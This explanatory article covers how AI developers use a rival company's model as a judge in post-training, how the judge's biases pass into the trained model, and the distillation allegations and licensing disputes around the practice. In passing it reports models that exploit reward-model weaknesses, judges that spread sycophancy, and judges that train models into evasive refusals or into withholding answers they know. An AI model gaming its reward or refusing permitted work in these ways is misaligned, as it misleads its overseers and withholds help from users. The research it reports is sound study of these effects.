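# Using a rival lab's AI model as judge or grader, and which of its values carry over

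## What does it mean to let another company's model do the judging?

A judge, or grader, is a language model that scores or compares another model's answers. AI developers use judges because a model in training writes far more answers than people could read, and because most of what users ask for (advice, explanations, a tactful email) has no answer key. A developer can use another company's model as the judge, either by paying to query one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or by downloading and running one that a competitor has published. A judge from a different developer is a rival judge, and the model that learns from a judge's verdicts is the trained model.

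Every AI judge has preferences that affect its scores. It may score long answers above short ones, or cautious answers above frank ones. The company that built it chose some of these preferences and never noticed others. A developer that trains on a rival model's judgments could import them without deciding to.

### From one prompt to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that such a model may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions. Post-training teaches the model to answer. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, and judging comes after that.

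Suppose someone who has lost the key to a garden shed asks the model how to open the padlock. The model writes three answers, which differ because the sampling is partly random. One explains how to pick the lock. Another gives the same explanation after a paragraph of warnings. A third declines and recommends a locksmith. All three are fluent, and the facts don't determine which is best, so the choice is a matter of taste.

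Two of these answers, plus a label saying which is better, make a preference pair. With tens of thousands of pairs, a developer can train a reward model, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that resemble the preferred ones, and it can then score unlabelled answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being developed writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine the developed model's behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*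 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can train a model directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. If the label favours the locksmith answer, refusing becomes a little more likely. Because the same weights produce all the model's answers, the update may also change how it responds to requests unrelated to padlocks.

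In rejection sampling, a cruder method, the model writes many answers to a prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the top-ranked one. Patel uses this method to show how a scorer's bias can come to dominate a model's answers. If the scorer ranks verbose answers higher, repeated rounds can produce a model that always gives overly long ones.

None of these methods depends on who or what supplies the verdicts. At first, people supplied them. AI feedback means training signals that come from a model's judgments instead of people's, and its appeal is mostly its low price. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the price of one human preference at $1 to $10 or more, and of one from a model such as GPT-4o at under a cent. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb from early debates on the subject, that human labels are noisy but not very biased while AI labels are "low-noise, high-bias".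 The bias matters more for the question of values, because a taste that points the same way in every pair does not cancel out over thousands of pairs, as random errors tend to.

### Where model judging came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the phrase "RL from AI Feedback". The Anthropic team wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Their model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received both as options in a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 written principles, such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it gave the two options became the label. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model.

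The judge, the principles and the trained model all came from Anthropic, so any leanings the judge had were at least the lab's own. Training too long against the judge's verdicts could still make the assistant harsh, or lead it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

Using one company's model to judge another's became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could stand in for human raters of chat assistants, including assistants that OpenAI had not built. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when the team swapped the order of two similar answers, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. When they padded a numbered list with a reworded copy of itself,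 GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts only to evaluate finished models, and training a model on such verdicts was a further step.

### Four jobs for a rival model

A rival model's most familiar job as a judge is labelling preference pairs. It reads two answers and picks one, and the developer trains on the picks. Anyone who reuses the dataset also reuses the rival model's judgments. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled answers, with starting the wave of DPO training.

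A rival's model can also score answers against a rubric, a set of written criteria, during reinforcement learning. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference pairs as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The judge's taste doesn't affect the criterion that requires exactly five distinct artefacts, but it matters a great deal for the one that asks for "engaging language that stimulates curiosity". In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses the Chinese lab DeepSeek of using Claude for this kind of grading.

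In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters when the rubric stays the same. They trained the same small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, under five different judges, four of them from other companies. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the gap between the best and worst judge was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. Answer length varied much more. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, 97% of answers hit a 4,000-character cap after training under OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 16% after training under Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 4% before any training.

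A developer can use a rival model to filter training data by asking it which existing examples are correct, safe or good enough to keep. The rival adds no text, but selection alone can steer a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a technique that keeps only the existing preference pairs that score highest under a chosen instruction. The remaining pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet DPO on them pushed several models towards flattery or misbehaviour, compared with training on a random subset. Researchers designed that filter to have this effect, so the result provides little evidence of how often an ordinary quality filter does the same by accident.

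The last job is grading the finished model, which GPT-4 did in the MT-Bench work. A final grade doesn't change the model's weights, but it does affect which model is released, because the developer compares several versions and releases the one with the best grades. One model can also do more than one job. In the experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was one of the five training judges and also graded the medical test.

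A reward model can inherit values from a rival's model without using any of its verdicts. Every reward model begins as an ordinary language model, and many developers start from one that a bigger company has published. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It cites two reward models from earlier work that one developer had trained on the same preference data. Given the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The difference in emphasis appeared again when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings, so it came from the base models' weights rather than from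 any judging by Meta or Google.

### A judge selects, a teacher supplies the words

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Lambert distinguishes two senses of the term. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. In the everyday sense, a developer trains a weaker model on text from a stronger one. Either way, the training material includes the teacher's phrasing, facts and stock apologies.

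A judge can only choose among answers the model already gives. If none of the padlock answers mentions the law, the judge can't reward mentioning it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, make this limit central to their account of what a model learns from a judge. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, describe an even narrower channel from judge to model, since the trained model in their experiments received only one number per answer.

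A judge can only select among answers that the model being trained produces, and can't add sentences of its own. Its influence can still grow, because training runs in rounds. An answer that appears once in twenty attempts can become the usual one if the judge scores it highest every time, and the next round then selects among variants of that answer.

Two common arrangements blur the line between judging and imitation. The first is DPO on public preference datasets, which developers like to reuse, as Rafailov and colleagues note. In many of these datasets, another model wrote the answers. DPO then raises the probability of text that the trained model never produced, so part of what it learns is imitation. The second arrangement is on-policy distillation, in which the trained model writes the answer and a second model scores each token (a word or word fragment) by how likely it would have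 been to write the same one. These scores pull the trained model towards the second model's habits. Lambert notes that this normally requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way, which is partly why the method is common within a single lab's family of models. Judges from rival labs mostly score the answer as a whole.

### What counts as a value

The "values" a judge might pass on are, loosely, consistent leanings in its verdicts on matters where competent people could disagree. Using the word does not imply that a language model believes things. *JudgeProfile* (2026) distinguishes detecting a quality in an answer from deciding how much it should count. Two judges can both detect that the padlock answer with warnings is more cautious and less direct and still rank it differently, so making a judge better at detecting such qualities does not settle whose priorities it should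 apply.

Four kinds of tilt matter here. The easiest to measure is style, which covers length, formatting and tone. The second is willingness to refuse, and *Constitutional AI* describes a case where this passed from human raters to a model. Crowdworkers whom Anthropic had earlier asked to choose the more harmless answer often rewarded evasive replies, and the resulting assistant sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. The third is moral emphasis, meaning which goods come first, as with love and freedom above. The fourth is political stance, meaning which side of a contested public question a judge scores higher or which framing it treats as neutral.

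### Three grades of evidence

It is much easier to show that a judge is biased than to show that its bias ended up in another developer's model. Studies in this field report three kinds of findings that are not interchangeable.

- **Biased verdicts:** the judge systematically favours some answers for reasons other than quality. A researcher needs only a set of answers and access to the judge.
- **Biased labels or reward model:** the tilt is still measurable in the finished preference dataset, or in the scores of a reward model.
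- **Changed model:** a model trained on the verdicts behaves differently from a copy trained on other verdicts, with everything else held fixed. The five-judge experiment on the Qwen model meets this standard, for medical scores and length. It did not measure moral or political leanings.

A judge's bias may not reach the trained model. The answers in a pair may not differ on the point the bias concerns, or other differences between them may outweigh it. The drift penalty may keep the model from changing, or the model may learn the bias only on the training prompts. In an exploratory test in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge instructed to favour a certain animal chose between pairs of answers that the trained model had written. Its verdicts produced no significant shift in the trained model. Judges with the preference trained into their weights produced significant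 shifts more consistently.

Yue and Vance provide the fullest evidence on this point, from 814 training runs in which small models learned either to answer a trivia question or to say "I don't know". Lenient judges rewarded some wrong answers, and the models memorised them question by question. A judge accepted errors from the model it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones. So a judge can repeatedly reward wrong answers with almost no effect on how the model answers other questions.

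An audit of verdicts can understate what happens to the trained model as well as overstate it. In the same experiments, one strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire or Yugoslavia. The model trained on those verdicts then refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never seen. The judge's estimates had shown only mild doubt, with a 0.96 chance that "Rome" was right for the Roman Republic.

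Evidence from reward models is more direct, but it still doesn't show how a trained chatbot will turn out. Christian and colleagues expect a reward model's ranking of "Freedom" above "Love" to show up in chatbots, which is a reasonable inference, but the reward model has not yet trained anything. A judge's accuracy also doesn't predict its effect very well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) finds that changing a judge's setup affects both the quality of its verdicts and their usefulness in training, but the two do not always move together.

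A result from Kim and Choi calls for caution in predicting a model's behaviour from a rival judge's verdicts. They planted a preference for an animal in judges from a different model family than the trained model. The preference affected the judges' scores, and training on those scores changed the model, but no transfer of the preference was detectable. Their models were tiny by current standards, and no reader could have spotted the preference in the text, so an open preference for long answers or firm refusals may well transfer more easily.

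## Which developers use rival judges, and are they allowed to?

The best records come from developers of open models, who often publish their training data with the model. Companies that only sell access to their models seldom disclose which judge they trained against. The public record therefore over-represents small models and non-profit labs, and probably understates how common rival judges are.

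### GPT-4 as the standard labeller

Cui and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with the UltraFeedback dataset. They gathered about 64,000 prompts and collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, ranging from small open chatbots to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored all of the roughly 256,000 answers, including its own, from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

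Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used those scores almost immediately to train a small chatbot called Zephyr. For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues (2023) treated the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They then ran DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, without collecting any human labels. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, and the Zephyr team acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it.

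The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, used a larger version of the recipe for Tülu 3 in November 2024. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rated answers on the same four qualities. Some answers came from the model Ai2 was training and the rest from other developers' models. The preference data for the 8-billion-parameter version contained about 270,000 pairs.

### Why a newer judge didn't help Olmo 3

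Ai2's December 2025 report on Olmo 3 says the team first replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge and used newer models to write the answers. The new pairs produced no gain over the previous Olmo's preference data and, if anything, gave worse results.

The team attributed the problem to a lack of contrast within the pairs. If every model in the pool writes well, the judge chooses between two good answers, and even a correct choice teaches the trained model little. Ai2 fixed this by putting weaker models back into the pool and using the worst answer as the rejected one. It also limited the length difference between the two answers in its chat pairs to 100 tokens, so that the model would not simply learn to write more.

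Alongside the judged pairs, Ai2 made others by a fixed rule. It sent each prompt to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. Geng and colleagues (2025) had already used such a rule to pair answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The model they trained on those pairs, without any verdicts from GPT-4o, matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. For Olmo 3, mixing judged and rule-made pairs worked better than using either kind alone. The final set held about 260,000 pairs.

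A rival judge may be easier to replace than its popularity suggests, at least when the goal is high benchmark scores, but those scores are a weak measure of taste. The fixed rule also has a drawback for anyone who wants to keep other companies' habits out of a model, because Qwen wrote all the preferred answers.

### From GPT to Qwen

Ai2 also had to score open-ended chat responses during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. It used Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download and run.

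The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, used the same judge, Qwen3-32B, when training its 2025 model, Apertus, to score answers on contested topics against a charter of Swiss values. For ordinary prompts, the team used a ready-made reward model that the Chinese company Skywork had built on Meta's Llama.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) is a mixed case. Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba into a reward model that reads two answers, reasons about them in writing, scores each for helpfulness and ranks the pair. Part of the training data was Nvidia's HelpSteer3, a set of more than 40,000 human comparisons. Nvidia's data therefore shaped much of what the reward model prefers, but the original Qwen model may have left traces of the kind that Christian and colleagues found with Llama and Gemma.

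Legal caution is one likely reason for the shift. When Wang and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia introduced HelpSteer2, an earlier version of that dataset, they noted that model providers restrict commercial use of preference data distilled from models such as GPT-4. Price may matter too, and so may repeatability, since a downloaded judge stays the same until its user changes it. On this short list, an open model from 2023 or 2024 most likely learned from a GPT-4 model's verdicts, while several from late 2025 learned from Qwen's.

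Some labs report using their own models as judges. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (December 2024) describes using V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, had Kimi K2 (July 2025) critique its own answers against rubrics. But Moonshot first taught K2 to judge with a mix of in-house and open preference datasets, and many open preference datasets consist of GPT-4 verdicts.

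### The allegation against DeepSeek

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic describes DeepSeek's methods differently. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and says one purpose was rubric-based grading, which "made Claude function as a reward model". The other purposes it lists were extracting reasoning and writing censorship-safe answers to political questions. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic does not date the exchanges or connect them to a particular DeepSeek model.

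Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek involved grading, so nobody outside the two companies knows the number of verdicts. Even if each exchange had produced one verdict, the total would be well below the number of answers that GPT-4 scored for UltraFeedback. DeepSeek also accounted for only about 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs. The grading could still matter, because tens of thousands of verdicts are enough to train a reward model.

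The evidence for the allegation is mostly Anthropic's own account. The company reports high confidence in its attributions and says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata. It reproduces an approximation of one suspicious prompt, which asks for data analysis, but none of the grading prompts. Just Security, a law and policy journal, repeats the reward-model description and cites a disclosure by OpenAI to a committee of the US House of Representatives as corroboration. That disclosure concerns code that DeepSeek employees wrote to get access to American models, so it supports the charge of covert access better than that of grading. Anthropic also doesn't claim to have found Claude's preferences in any DeepSeek model, so the allegation establishes at most that DeepSeek used a rival's model as a judge.

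Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treat grading as an established technique. Their *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists it under "reward modeling" as one of four ways to exploit an American model, along with generating synthetic data, extracting chains of thought (a model's written reasoning) and cleaning training data. They argue that hard tasks need a strong grader. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can tell whether a program still has all its features after being converted to another programming language. Because that question has a right answer, the rival's model mainly contributes competence rather than taste.

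### What the US agencies alleged

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the most detailed official accusation so far, in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the core of the firms' AI development strategy. The White House had made a broader accusation in April, in a memo about proxy accounts and jailbreaks that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent to federal agencies, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

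The agencies don't mention grading, rubrics or reward models in their summary or in their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot. The DeepSeek account lists legal work, creative writing, agentic functions and question answering, among other skills. The agencies do write that Moonshot and MiniMax distilled "reinforcement learning" capabilities, which could include grading but could also refer to making practice tasks, a use that Anthropic describes too. The "quality evaluation frameworks" they mention are instead for detecting whether an American provider has started to tamper with its answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the alleged techniques at length and doesn't mention grading either. The advisory is therefore weak support for the claim that Chinese labs train on American models' verdicts, whatever its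 merits as evidence of copying.

Some of its details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and connect it to the training of V3 and of R1, which was released in January 2025. Yet their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. Loose dating or later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of this. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which SecureWorld describes as an inference without direct evidence of state direction.

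Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It warned that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. None of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

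In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from an American one. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quoted independent researchers who saw no evidence for this and some who pointed to the model's technical innovations. The September advisory repeats the accusation and names Claude Fable 5 as a source.

### What contracts and licences allow

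The three big American providers all restrict the use of their models to build rivals. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product, including training competing AI models. Google's Gemini API terms forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it.

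A judge model's verdict, such as a score of 4 out of 5, fits OpenAI's definition of output, which covers whatever a customer receives from the service in response to an input. Nvidia's researchers evidently assumed this when they wrote about GPT-4 preference data. Whether a verdict is output hardly matters under Anthropic's and Google's clauses, because they depend on the customer's purpose in using the service. OpenAI's business terms have also included an exception for models that classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute them. A developer would struggle to rely on that exception for a private reward model used to train a competing chatbot, even though a reward model somewhat resembles a classifier.

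The word "compete" is harder to apply. Ai2 is a non-profit that gives its models away, and it has published its use of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges. CNAS cites Olmo 3 as an example of ordinary, legitimate distillation. It calls distillation "adversarial" only when the access is unauthorised and the developer is a foreign adversary or subject to one. By that standard, Ai2's GPT labels differ from DeepSeek's alleged Claude grades in how each lab got access and where it is based, though both labs used the verdicts in much the same way. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese lab breaks its rules by using Claude for any purpose.

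A lab's terms are also harder to apply once a customer shares the model's verdicts with others. Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it for almost any purpose. A developer who downloads its GPT-4 scores from a public website may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. Ai2 warns users of its Tülu 3 data that some of it comes from third-party models with their own terms, but leaves them to work out what that means for them. Some people in the industry claim that data vendors use several labs' models to write and check data for all their customers. If so, a developer could pay for a rival's verdicts without knowing it, but the claim is hard to test because these pipelines are private.

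Licences for downloadable models are usually more generous, though they vary:

- **Qwen3 and gpt-oss:** Alibaba and OpenAI released these models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no ban on training competitors.
- **DeepSeek-R1:** DeepSeek chose the MIT licence and expressly allows other developers to distil the model.
- **Llama:** Meta's early licences banned using Llama's "output or results" to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1 it has allowed this, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.
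- **Gemma 3:** Google's terms extend to models that someone trains on Gemma's output in order to make them perform similarly to Gemma. Whether that describes a model that Gemma has only graded is open to argument.

The federal advisory's list of models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI offers that model as a free download under a licence that allows this kind of use.

Courts have done little to clarify what is allowed. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to act on. Congress may supply a definition. According to CNAS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill in April 2026 to identify and punish unauthorised extraction of model capabilities.

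### Should providers be able to forbid it?

The commercial argument for restrictions is that they limit free riding. A provider spends heavily to build a model that can distinguish good work from bad, and a competitor can get some of that ability for the price of the queries. CNAS adds that the competitor saves scarce computing power because the grading runs on American machines. Anthropic argues that this weakens export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to preserve an American lead.

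CNAS concedes that nobody can measure how much Chinese labs gain from distillation. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Even if they had both, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS infers a benefit partly from the effort these companies put in. That is reasonable for distillation as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from grading.

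Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, also treats distillation as a safety issue and focuses particularly on protecting a model's exact reasoning traces. The safety argument is stronger against copying a model's answers than against using it as a grader, because a bare score reveals no reasoning trace or dangerous instructions. Scores can still help a competitor train a more capable model, and whether that model picks up any of the judge's caution depends on what the rubric specifies and how well refusals transfer.

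Critics of broad restrictions include large American companies. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. Caixin Global reports that the signatories called distillation essential for evaluating and improving models and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through narrower legal and commercial rules. The reference to evaluation matters for judges because a strict reading of the providers' terms would prohibit a routine form of testing. A developer that uses GPT or Claude to compare two versions of its own chatbot is arguably using the service to develop a competitor, even if it never trains on the verdicts.

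China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American AI companies are themselves facing lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material they trained on. Those lawsuits don't excuse fraudulent accounts, but they make it harder for the companies to argue on principle that nobody may learn from their models' output without permission.

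Enforcement could also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The three agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. According to SecureWorld, the provider would tell legitimate safety researchers but not the suspected customer. The Next Web points out that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Grading is especially likely to be mistaken for distillation because it involves huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow skill, which is close to Anthropic's description of a distillation attack. CNAS also lists large-scale evaluation of outputs among the signals that providers could look for. A university lab that graded answers with a hosted model might unknowingly train on degraded verdicts and blame its own method for the poor results.

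Restrictions on hosted models also give developers a reason to use downloadable judges, and Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative both chose one from Alibaba. This replaces one company's leanings with another's. But downloadable judges are more practical for research because anyone can rerun them on the same answers and check what they rewarded, while a hosted judge may change or disappear.

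## How does a judge's taste get into the model it grades?

A judge's taste can reach the trained model only through the judge's verdicts, whether the developer rents the judge or downloads it. Simple algebra shows how a mild taste in those verdicts can become a strong habit in the model. In experiments on formatting and flattery, researchers have traced such tastes part of the way from judge to trained model, and in a few cases all the way.

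### The arithmetic of a small bias

Suppose a judge's score for an answer has two parts:

r = q + d

Here r is the score, q is the answer's true quality and d is a bonus the judge gives for some trait, such as hedging ("you may want to consider whether..."). Answers without the trait get no bonus. The trait could be anything the judge rewards consistently, including resemblance to its own prose or a pattern that no reader would notice.

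Reinforcement learning looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, b, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues set out in their statistical survey of learning from feedback. For any prompt:

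new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/b)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and is used here because the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A smaller b means a weaker penalty, so the same difference in score moves the model further.

Now compare the hedged answers with the plain ones. The rescaling affects both groups equally, so it cancels out of the ratio between them. If the two groups are otherwise equal in quality, q cancels too, and only the bonus is left:

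new odds of hedging = old odds × exp(d/b)

If a model hedges in 10% of its answers, its odds of hedging are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. With d = 0.5 and b = 0.25, exp(d/b) is exp(2), or about 7.4. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises them to about 0.82, so the model now hedges in about 45% of its answers.

A bonus of 0.5 is a mild taste. Developers usually convert pairwise verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. On that scale, a 0.5 bonus means the judge picks the hedged answer in 62% of otherwise equal pairs. Someone who checked a few dozen verdicts could easily miss that preference.

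The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal quality. If hedging made answers worse by 0.3 on the same scale, the net bonus would be 0.2 and hedging would reach only about 20%. If it made them worse by more than 0.5, training would reduce hedging despite the judge's taste. A judge's taste therefore has the most influence where differences in quality are small or hard to define. The formula also assumes training runs to completion, but developers usually stop earlier.

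### Repeated rounds, and traits the model never shows

If the developer starts a second round from the new model and measures drift from there, the odds rise 7.4-fold again and hedging reaches about 86%. The judge gives hedging the same bonus as before, but the first round has already shifted the model toward hedging. If the developer instead keeps measuring drift from the original model, a second round with the same judge has the same solution as the first, and hedging stays at 45%.

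The table shows the formula's results for models that start with different amounts of hedging, with d and b as before and the starting point reset each round.

| Hedging at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

As the top row shows, selection by a judge cannot add a trait that the trained model never produces, because multiplying zero by 7.4 gives zero. In theory, a habit that appears in one answer in 10,000 would reach 69% after five rounds. But the model has to produce the habit while the judge is scoring, and a round of 5,000 answers would have only about a 40% chance of containing even one example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, accordingly calls a wrongly rewarded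 pattern exploitable only if the model produces it often enough for training to reinforce it.

A model that always does the same thing is also hard to change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact expression for how much any yes-or-no trait changes. One of its factors is the share of answers with the trait multiplied by the share without it. That product is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when the model never varies. A rival judge should therefore have the most influence on questions where the trained model's answers already differ between attempts.

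These limits are looser for DPO on public datasets, where other models wrote many of the answers.

### Why consistent bias is worse than random error

Most of the harm from a judge's mistakes comes from the ones that follow a pattern, because those are the only ones a model can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is right. An error is systematic if that chance also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

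Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, at random. The review shows that, for a common form of reinforcement learning, the training signal shrinks to 1 − 0.1 − 0.2, or 70% of its full strength, but still points in the right direction. More data can make up for a weaker signal, but it can't correct for a bonus in the judge's verdicts, because the extra verdicts contain the same bonus.

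Some systematic errors do more damage than others. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Consistently rejecting certain right answers had an effect much like random noise, but when the checker consistently accepted certain wrong ones, the results ranged from a plateau below full performance to collapse.

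An overly strict judge can still do harm. In Yue and Vance's trivia experiments, a strict judge taught its model to withhold almost all the capitals of former states that it knew. The result probably differed from the arithmetic one because the trivia model could fall back on "I don't know", while a model doing arithmetic gains nothing by giving up. Many chatbots can similarly fall back on a refusal or a vague answer.

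A reward model that predicts the existing labels well can still be badly wrong about kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the labelled pairs, so a good accuracy score offers limited reassurance. Liu and colleagues point out that training moves the model being trained towards whatever answers score highest, including answers of these kinds.

### DPO, rejection sampling and online training

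DPO has the same ideal solution as penalised reinforcement learning, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the model can pick up a taste for hedging only from pairs in which one answer hedges and the other doesn't. Shapira and colleagues show that the strength of the judge's preferences also matters, since a few strong verdicts against a trait can outweigh many mild ones in its favour. If the judge picks the hedged answer in every otherwise equal pair, no finite bonus for hedging fits its verdicts, and DPO keeps pushing the model towards hedging until the developer stops training.

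Rejection sampling uses only the ranking of the answers, so the size of the bonus can stop mattering. Suppose the model hedges in 10% of its answers, and the developer keeps the top-scoring of four equally good answers to each prompt. At least one of the four will hedge on 34% of prompts (1 − 0.9⁴), so fine-tuning on the winners would raise hedging to about 34%, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.001. With 16 answers per prompt, the figure is 81%. When quality varies, a tiny bonus decides only near-ties. Rejection sampling also has a ceiling that the other methods lack, because choosing the best of N answers can't make any answer more than N times as likely.

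In online training, the judge or reward model scores new answers from the model as it changes. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that online training produced more bias than offline training when the reward model favoured bold text and lists. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, either in one pass over 60,000 prompts or in three rounds of 20,000. In each round, the model wrote new answers and the researchers reset the starting point for the drift penalty. After one round, the model was about as biased as the single-pass model, and it ended up considerably more biased. PPO, a widely used online reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more bias than the single pass of DPO.

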